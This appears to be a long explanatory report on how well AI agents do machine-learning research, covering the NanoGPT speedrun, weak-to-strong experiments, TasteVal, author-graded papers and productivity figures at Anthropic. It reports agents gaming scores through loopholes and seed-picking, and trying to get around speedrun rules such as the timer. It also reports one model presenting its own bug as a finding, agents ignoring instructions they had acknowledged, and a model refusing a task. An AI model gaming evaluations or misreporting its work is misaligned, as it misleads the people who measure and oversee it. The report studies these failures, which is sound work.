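Agents can improve on the best human work without being able to replace the people who did it. Cunningham and Shetty, of METR, explain this by comparing research to picking apples, where each apple is a possible improvement to a program. An agent is like a cheap, quick robot that can reach only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree.

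Suppose a share λ of the apples is within the robot's reach. Each dollar spent on people or agents finds a fixed fraction of the apples they can reach that are still on the tree. If x_H is the spending on people, x_A is the spending on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples, then

share of apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high ones, where spending on agents has no effect.

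For example, suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with rates of 1 and 0.1 per $1,000. With the first $1,000, agents alone pick 25% of the apples, while people alone pick 10%. At about $5,100, each has picked 40%. At $10,000, people have picked 63%, but agents are still at 40% because they have picked all the apples they can reach. Buying a second agent doesn't help, because it can only reach the same branches.

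The cheapest plan is to start with agents and switch to people once a dollar spent on either would pick the same number of apples. In the example, that happens after about $1,800, when agents have picked a third of the apples. People would have charged about $4,100 to pick that many, so the agents save $2,300. After the switch, each dollar spent on people removes the same fraction of the remaining apples as it would have without agents. The agents give the project a head start but don't speed up the work that follows, until a better agent can reach higher apples.

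The model also shows why an agent's results depend on who has already worked on a program. If another agent has, few easy improvements are left. If only people have, the model assumes that they found easy and hard improvements at the same rate, so a new agent can still reach 40% of what remains. That assumption probably overstates how much agents can still find. NanoGPT contestants used mostly imported ideas first and invented more later, which suggests that people also start with the easy improvements.

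Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could improve an already optimised program by as much as a professional would in about a week to a month.

### What $10,000 of agent work buys

METR has since defined a measure of the point where people catch up, called the agent's expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which people would have improved a program by as much as the agent did, which is about $5,100 in the apple example. Agents give better value until spending reaches the horizon, after which people do.

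METR first estimated the cost of the human labour behind each 1% improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two prolific contributors said in interviews that six of their records took about 142 hours and together brought a 9.8% improvement, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the hours behind every record, corrected its estimates using the interviews, and got 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500. This cost stayed surprisingly steady as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

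Improving this fixed score also took a lot of exploration, according to the interviews. One contributor mostly looked through the test text and the model's parameters for anything odd, then formed a hypothesis. For one record, he spent about 20 hours exploring, mainly on ideas that failed, and only three to five hours tuning the one that worked. Another record came from trying about 30 ideas over three days, of which one worked. Each contributor had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

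In July 2026, METR reported on six models that it had set to work on record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had constant access to 32 H100 chips. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient and encouraged too many experiments, but lower costs would not have raised the best speed-up much.

METR found no improvement when it retimed the final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, though both models had seemed to make progress. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will pick up lucky timings. The other four models made real gains and had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and ended with a gain of about 1.5%. METR estimates that people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

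The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's was worth adopting. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, which the agent tried after noticing slow steps in the training logs. He described the changes overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models. He also rejected a few as too brittle, including one that stopped updating part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which helps in the contest but has little use elsewhere.

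The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120 if people can gain 1% for $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if the same gain costs them $10,000. The true cost may well be higher than METR's estimate. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and discussion, which METR left out of its estimate of 1,650 hours for everyone's work on all the records.

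The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and there don't seem to be any published horizons for later models either. Scores on Anthropic's speed test have risen quickly, so METR's horizons may already be well out of date.

METR also tested only agents working alone. A person who chooses the ideas and leaves the tuning to an agent might do better than either would alone.

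### Nine agents against two researchers

Speed is an unusually simple goal. Anthropic also tried agents on an open research problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, turned it into a score called the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak model's score)

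The best possible score is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

The test involved predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could read one another's findings and had the code for the researchers' methods.

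The agents did more than tune settings. One of their methods, which recovered 93% of the gap, searched the strong model's internals for a pattern distinguishing good answers from bad ones, then gave more weight to training examples where that pattern agreed with the weak model. Wen and colleagues say they had expected several of the agents' successful approaches to fail. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste.

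The agents had advantages in this comparison, however. The two researchers were adapting published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. People also gave each agent a different starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, but they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers.

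The agents could also submit unlimited answers and see the score each time, which helped them find loopholes. On a mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. On a coding task, one ran the programs to see which were correct. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Agents also resubmitted methods with different random seeds and kept the highest-scoring results.

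The agents' best method still recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, with only its settings changed. Another strong method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor for code.

Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, but it improved Sonnet's score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They attribute this to the larger model's preferences between answers being too weak for the method to use, and they suspect that measuring those preferences better would help. One trial of one method can't settle whether the agents' ideas work at full scale, but it shows that a very high score on small models doesn't guarantee a clear improvement on a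 larger one.

### Wasted chip time

If compute is the main bottleneck, the number of experiments an agent needs also matters. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (Yang and Cao, 2026) compared four search strategies on 12 programming tasks, with 500 tests for each search. Some strategies improved quickly and then levelled off, while others started slowly and ended higher. No strategy was the most efficient on every task. Ranking strategies by final score hides these differences, which matter much more when a test takes a day than when it takes a second.

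*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chip time agents waste when they run experiments to answer a question. Its simulated chips replayed recorded training runs at their original speed, so the agents saw realistic results and had to wait for them. Because the runs were recorded, the researchers knew the right answers in advance.

In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine new optimisers to adopt. An optimiser qualified only if it took at most 25% longer than the existing one and reached a clearly lower loss. Eight of the nine could be ruled out within half an hour, so a careful engineer would have stopped testing them and finished in 4.0 hours. Claude ran all 50 available training runs to the end and took 19.0 hours. Its answer was correct, and the chips were busy 93% of the time. The tokens cost about $2, and the chips would have cost about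 $520.

Across nine tasks and eight models, chips spent 52% of their time on work needed for the answer, 22% on unnecessary work and 26% idle. Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks where agents had been wasteful and simple remedies had failed, so these figures aren't typical of research. They do show that waste persists in recent models, including GPT-6 Astra.

Telling agents to keep every chip busy reduced idle time while jobs were waiting, but it also encouraged them to run more unnecessary experiments. A more successful approach had the agent first list the jobs it might need and say which early results would make other jobs unnecessary. An ordinary program then started and stopped the jobs, and called on the agent only to judge results. This removed more than 80% of the extra time across five models.

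The remaining waste came largely from poor judgement in the plans. In one task, the agent had to compare three optimisers using up to 49 training runs, and 24 were enough for a confident answer. Many plans didn't include a check for whether the evidence was already sufficient, so the program ran every planned experiment. Judging when to stop is also part of research taste, and an agent that lacks it would still get full marks if only its final answer were scored.

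### Decisions made before the search starts

In all of these tests, people had already chosen a problem and decided how to measure progress. They had usually also ruled out some kinds of work. For example, Autoresearch doesn't let agents change the training data, so success there doesn't show whether they can do the data work that Lambert considers so dependent on intuition. Anthropic chose its safety problem partly because it had a single objective score, and says that most problems in the field are much less tidy.

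Designing a score that agents can't cheat also takes work. METR revised its version of the speedrun several times after watching agents try to get around the rules. In the final version, agents can't edit the timer or report their own loss, and the software checks that the model is untrained when timing starts. Wen and colleagues think the main difficulty in this kind of research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations where agents can raise their scores without merely fitting the test.

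The other decision is where the agents start. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of agent loop on three public training programs. The agents proposed changes, tested them and read one another's results, and no person intervened during the search.

| Task | Experiments | Starting score | Final score | Improvement |
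|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat: raise CORE, an average of test scores | 200 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10: train an image classifier faster | 97 | 26.4 seconds | 25.1 seconds | 4.6% |
| Parameter Golf: lower the loss of a tiny language model | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 0.8% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because a 1% fall in loss may be harder to achieve than a 1% rise in test scores. But the starting points help explain the differences. In NanoChat, an agent found that the attention calculation was using a slow method on the researchers' hardware. Switching to a faster one left time to train on more text, which raised the score. The Parameter Golf agents began from a leading entry in a public contest, which had already lowered the loss from 1.2244 to 1.0810. That was about 16 times the further drop the agents achieved in 900 experiments. In all three tasks, the agents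 mostly combined known techniques.

An AI company's main training code is probably more like the Parameter Golf entry, because skilled engineers have been improving it for years and now have agents helping them. We therefore can't infer from a 52-fold speed-up on a slow script whether an agent would make that code even another 1% faster. The speed-up is more relevant to the code that researchers write for a single experiment, which they seldom have time to tune.

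## Experiments that measure research judgement apart from coding

An agent's final score doesn't show whether it chose its experiments well or ran hundreds of poor ones and kept the few that worked. In 2026 several groups tried to measure judgement separately, by giving the coding to another agent or by having experts grade the reasoning. The best model now outperforms experienced researchers on one of these tests, but even strong models fail on others.

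### Where research taste might come from

In a more exact version of Lambert's idea of intuition, taste is a stock that grows and shrinks. A researcher adds to it by noticing what tends to work in her own and other people's experiments. She loses some of it as she forgets and as the field moves on to models for which the old lessons no longer hold. For example, much of what someone knew about tuning an LSTM in 2016 would have been little help with a Transformer.

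Suppose she sees E experiments a year, gains s units of taste from each and loses a fraction d of her stock every year. Her taste stops growing when the gains equal the losses, which happens at

taste = s × E ÷ d

If a researcher sees 100 experiments a year, gains one unit of judgement from each and loses a quarter of her total each year, she levels off at 400 units. With enough compute for 200 experiments a year, she would eventually reach 800. Hiring a colleague to watch the same 100 experiments would leave each of them at 400.

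On this account, compute and intuition are hard to separate as bottlenecks, because extra compute lets researchers run more experiments, and watching those experiments helps them choose later ones better. Improving their intuition without extra compute would require learning more from each experiment, which is difficult for people who are already very good.

Thinking harder may help less than one would hope. Suppose the quality of a researcher's ideas follows a bell curve, and she can always recognise her best one. The best of 10 ideas will then be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in effort brings a smaller gain. Researchers can do better than this by refining their earlier ideas, but they often fail to recognise the best one.

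Nobody seems to have measured how fast research taste grows or fades. It's also unclear how the account applies to AI models, which are trained on descriptions of far more experiments than any person has read about, though mostly in papers that leave out the failures.

### How TasteVal separates the researcher from the coder

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, splits research between two agents. The model being tested acts as the Researcher. It describes experiments in ordinary language, reads the reports and decides what to do next, but can't run experiments itself. Claude Opus 4.8 always acts as the Coder, and nobody tells it whether a person or a model proposed the experiment.

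Two monitoring models keep the roles separate. One rejects descriptions that include code or leave research decisions to the Coder. The other rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests a next step.

The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data, training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of working time on one H100 chip and can last at most 120 hours overall. The Researcher sees a validation score for each submission, but the final result comes from separate test data that it never sees.

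Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but they published one they didn't use. In that task, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion in uncleaned web text in nine languages. The Coder then trains a 33.5-million-parameter model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on clean text, with every language counting equally.

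The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. Under an equal split, each language would get about 55.5 million tokens, so the model would see the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher must judge whether that much repetition is worthwhile, how to recognise junk in nine languages and how to order the documents. In a sample exchange, it begins with an equal split and no filtering as a baseline for later experiments. These judgements are close to the work that Lambert says depends on intuition, except that the Researcher gets a score within hours.

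For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so the baseline is higher than an average expert's performance.

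### Calculating the compute multiplier

TasteVal measures taste by the experimental compute it saves. It compares the two attempts at the final score of whichever did worse:

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed ÷ hours the model needed

The attempt that did worse counts as having used all 40 hours. If an expert finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model finishes with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

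Averages across tasks are geometric means, so savings and losses of the same proportion cancel out. A model with a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another averages 1.

Comparing every model directly with the experts would make very weak and very strong models hard to rank. For example, once a model passes the expert's best score, its later progress doesn't affect its multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn instead compare each model with a reference close to its own level, either GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result to a multiple of the experts' efficiency. If a new model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.1 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier is 2.2.

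The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it makes as much progress in about 17 hours of chip time as the best expert attempts made in 40. Opus 4.8 has a multiplier of 0.84, which is too close to 1 to distinguish it from the experts. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts matched its final results in under three hours.

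The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but scoring the experts on the same seven tasks hardly changes its result. An audit found no cheating in the newest models' official submissions.

The models' advantage over experts is much larger in money than in chip time. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and the other agents, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. If compute is scarce and labour is cheap, however, the chip-time multiplier of 2.3 is the more relevant comparison.

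### Why the multiplier accelerated when final scores didn't

The compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the final results on a scale where a naive submission gets 0 and the best expert attempt gets 1. The models' scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

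Both trends can be true because experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose an expert's score is 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 0.5. If its successor finishes at 1.0, the multiplier doubles to 1, although the score has risen by only 11%. Once the expert's curve flattens, a slightly better result corresponds to a large saving in compute.

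The multiplier is therefore the better guide for a company that wants to reach a known level of performance sooner, while the slower trend in final scores seems more relevant to a company that needs a result nobody has achieved. Forecasts that extrapolate the three-month doubling also depend on less than a year of data, and Jaffe and Sherburn are unsure exactly when the trend changed.

Final scores improved partly because newer models kept making progress for longer. 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved their test score after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

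### How the models and experts chose experiments

To see whether the models produced new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and label 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published components in a new way, "modified" ones changed the structure of a component, and "invented" ones contained a structural component that wasn't in the literature.

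None of the 540 submissions was an invention. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed and rejected ones, and found no inventions among them either. Most attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 ended in tuned submissions, and most above 0.5 ended in composed ones. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the result doesn't show that people have a kind of creativity that models lack. Combining known methods is probably the best use of 40 hours on one chip. People did invent things for the NanoGPT speedrun, but that contest had been running for nearly two years.

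The experts and Fable 5.1 differed more clearly in how they handled chance. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Without such repeats, a researcher can mistake chance for improvement. If a researcher tries 20 useless changes, the best will on average look nearly two standard deviations better than no change at all.

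The experts also monitored the work more closely than the models did. They usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and rarely cancelled any of them except because of bugs. All the experts questioned a separate agent about the Coder's progress, asking a median of 28 questions per attempt. The models asked questions in only 69% of their attempts, with a median of four in those attempts.

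Fable 5.1 still had a multiplier of about 1.7, although the interval includes 1. Failing to account for chance can't have hurt its results much here, probably because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose scores have little noise. It could hurt results far more in noisier research.

### Predicting results and thinking for longer

Part of intuition is knowing roughly how an experiment will turn out. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by giving models descriptions of 1,173 TasteVal experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempt, and asking them to predict each score. They divided the prediction error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that attempt.

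Guessing that the score will be the same as the previous one gives an error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because retraining the same model with a new random seed changes the result. The best models have an error of around 0.41, about halfway between the two. They can therefore predict some results, but not nearly accurately enough to replace the experiments.

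Predictions have improved gradually since 2023, and on the current trend models would close 90% of the gap only in late 2030. If choosing experiments depended mainly on predicting their results, predictions should have improved sharply in late 2025, when the compute multiplier jumped. Some other skill probably explains much of the multiplier's jump, such as reading results correctly or knowing which published methods to combine.

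Jaffe and Sherburn also tried making Opus 5.0 think for longer. Between experiments, it had to keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with compute and cost 53% more, but the interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there might be no true effect. It did read more widely, often write down numerical predictions before seeing a result, and list the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Some of the good habits missing from ordinary attempts may therefore depend more on effort or instructions than on ability.

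### Taking away the score

TasteVal's tasks are unusually well defined because the Researcher always has a measure of how well it is doing. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn created versions that describe the goal but withhold the scoring method, the validation data and all the scores, so the Researcher has to work out its own way to measure progress, as researchers usually do.

Without the score, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057, so each model lost about half of its efficiency. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts still had a score in their attempts.

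Both models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 4.5 usually tested on a held-out part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 more often guessed what the hidden test data would look like and found public datasets that resembled it. Choosing a measure is exploratory work, and Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at it here.

### The parts of taste that TasteVal omits

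The test's largest omission is choosing what to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn chose all the problems, and a researcher who designs excellent experiments for a pointless problem would still do well. The test also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a project is worth continuing, because every attempt must use its whole budget.

The experiments are small, and scoring typically takes under ten minutes, so they don't test whether a researcher can judge if a result on one chip will hold in a training run on thousands. The budget also allows only one experiment at a time, whereas companies run many in parallel. Running experiments in parallel produces results faster, but the researcher has to choose them all before seeing any results.

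The experts had years of general experience but only days to learn how these particular datasets and models behaved, which is another disadvantage that the stock account of taste would predict. A researcher who has worked on the same model for a year might beat the baseline easily.

Separating the two roles could handicap models that learn from writing the code, as one of Owen's interviewees thought people do. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it got when it worked only as Researcher. It did about three times as many training runs when it did both jobs, but apparently didn't learn any more from them.

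### Two research questions graded by the original authors

In a harder test, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the questions from two unpublished papers and let it decide what would count as an answer. They call this a shadow evaluation. Each paper's original authors grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference. These authors know the problem far better than an ordinary reviewer, and the agent can't look up their answer.

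One of the two questions was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on the model, plus credits for chips.

The authors gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that the agent had made "a huge leap" in concluding that no useful signal existed after trying a few unsuccessful ones.

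The agents had started well. Both graders found the early hypotheses similar to their own first ideas, and the literature reviews impressed them. The trouble came when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result needs. They tested ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings.
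- They responded to criticism without creativity. When AI reviewers found flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They didn't backtrack far enough. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, with more than 100 hours left.
- They used their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviews were still negative.
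- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which alone would have led the conference to reject them.

The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration. It settled on a method after five hours, when a quick test of its first idea gave some positive results.

In some fifteen rounds of self-review, the AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could serve as a training signal, since models may recognise bad research before they can produce good research. Because both papers were poor, though, the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

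The agents also didn't exaggerate, and they dropped their more marketable initial claims when the evidence was against them. One grader was interested in a minor result, which was that training a model to adopt only the style of a misaligned model did not make it misbehave more broadly.

### How far two papers can be trusted as evidence

Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders might also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

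As one of several checks, they repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, to see whether the agent software was at fault. Most of the failures recurred, but this agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It did find and use a dataset with real changes in the data, which the earlier agents had almost entirely avoided.

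Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures, nine expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix, which didn't happen. These AI researchers had underestimated the agents' engineering and were more accurate about their judgement.

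*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines 800 attempts at 100 research tasks in seven fields and distinguishes 45 patterns of failure, which suggests that a list of five kinds is incomplete. It classifies each pattern by the stage at which it appears and by its cause, since one cause can produce different symptoms. For instance, an agent that stops exploring too early might produce a thin experiment in one project and an overconfident conclusion in another.

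### Testing models on a research group's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its employees' regular tasks, which range from designing graphics to planning research projects. Its first large round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's work mostly concerns trends in AI, so these tasks test machine-learning research less directly than TasteVal does, but the graders applied the same standards they use for staff.

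Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code had worked as written, so no error message would have revealed the mistake, but a careful researcher would have wondered why so many answers were missing.

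*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for using models to check their own research.

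Fable 5.2's score of 82% doesn't mean that it can do 82% of the job, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest ones and someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. A failed task can also hide real progress. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI has also partly automated that step in its own work.

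### Choosing the next step in real research sessions

Anthropic studied much smaller decisions for *When AI builds itself*. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

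Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had turned out badly, so those figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Someone with worse judgement could often improve on decisions selected this way. Mythos Preview still failed to beat the researcher's choice in 36% of the comparisons.

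Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Combining the two results gives a rough sense of how much the selection matters. If a share q of all decisions are detours, and the rest are strong moves, the model's overall rate of winning is

0.64 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

This reaches 50% only when q is about 68%, so Mythos Preview would win half the time only if the people it worked with went astray in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The estimate is crude because many decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, and because Anthropic doesn't give the 20% figure separately for each model.

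The second set of moments shows that the judge didn't simply favour Claude's suggestions. But nobody carried those suggestions out, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out. TasteVal runs the experiments, so a clever-sounding proposal that fails gets a bad score. Anthropic's comparison is more useful for measuring improvement between models, because it tests them all on the same 129 moments.

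### Why one model can match experts and still fail

The results conflict most sharply for Opus 4.8, which came close to the best expert attempts on TasteVal but wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues that got a reject and a strong reject. Both results come from the same model, so newer models can't explain the difference, although they may explain why Opus 5.5 does better still.

The missing score probably explains some of it. Removing the score roughly halved the efficiency of the two models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, but Opus 5.0 still did useful work. Those models still had a hidden score to aim for, and the task description explained the goal. The agents writing papers had to decide what evidence would settle the question, and both graders found the worst mistakes in those decisions.

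The human standard was also different. TasteVal's experts had 40 chip-hours on an unfamiliar problem, while the researchers who wrote the two papers had spent months on theirs and used far more compute. A person given six days to work on someone else's research question might well have received a poor grade too. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that, so their study shows that the agents fell short of a conference paper, but not how they compare with a person working under the same conditions.

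There is much more agreement about how models go wrong. Fable 5.1 seldom checked whether an improvement could be due to chance, Opus 4.8 took a few small failures as proof that a method couldn't work, and GPT-6 Astra mistook the effect of a faulty setting for a discovery. All three ran their experiments competently but misjudged how much the results showed. This weakness is narrower than a general lack of intuition, but it can do more damage as experiments get cheaper and agents run more of them.

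Some of these failures look fixable with ordinary procedures. Software could require an agent to repeat any apparent gain with new random seeds, or to look into missing answers before reporting a result. Instructions alone may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents acknowledged these rules and later ignored them. It's also much harder to write a rule for when a failing project needs a new idea instead of one more experiment.

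## What has been measured inside AI companies

Tests with fixed budgets show where agents fail, but not how much agents speed up work at a company whose researchers use them every day. Most of the public evidence on that speedup comes from Anthropic, and it covers three quantities that are easy to confuse: how much code people produce, how much research each person gets done, and how fast the company's models improve. A researcher who produces eight times as much code may finish only three times as many useful experiments, and if those experiments wait for chips, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

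### How much code Claude writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but these include scripts and experimental code. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made a similar claim earlier but added that it didn't hold for every team. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average at the time closer to 50%.

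A high share might mean only that agents are saving people some typing, not that more gets done, so Anthropic also reports how much code each engineer merges per day. That amount stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then reached 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. The figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the past year, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise.

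Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer work on them for that long, so they were probably worth less to the company than four years of its usual work.

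Anthropic also had a copy of Claude judge how often coding sessions succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One of these sessions dealt with a routine upgrade that had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. The cause was unknown at the start, but the goal was clear and anyone could see whether the jobs still crashed, so the result was much easier to check than that of most exploratory research.

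Much less is public about other companies. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing fraction of working days, a single contributor produced changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

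### What people say they gain, and what trials can measure

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude many tasks people do only because AI has made them easy. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

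Taken literally, fourfold productivity is a very strong claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one reading, in which Anthropic would be just as happy to give up the AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in one hour without tiring. People who say they are four times as productive may mean something much weaker, such as that they finish a typical coding task in a quarter of the time.

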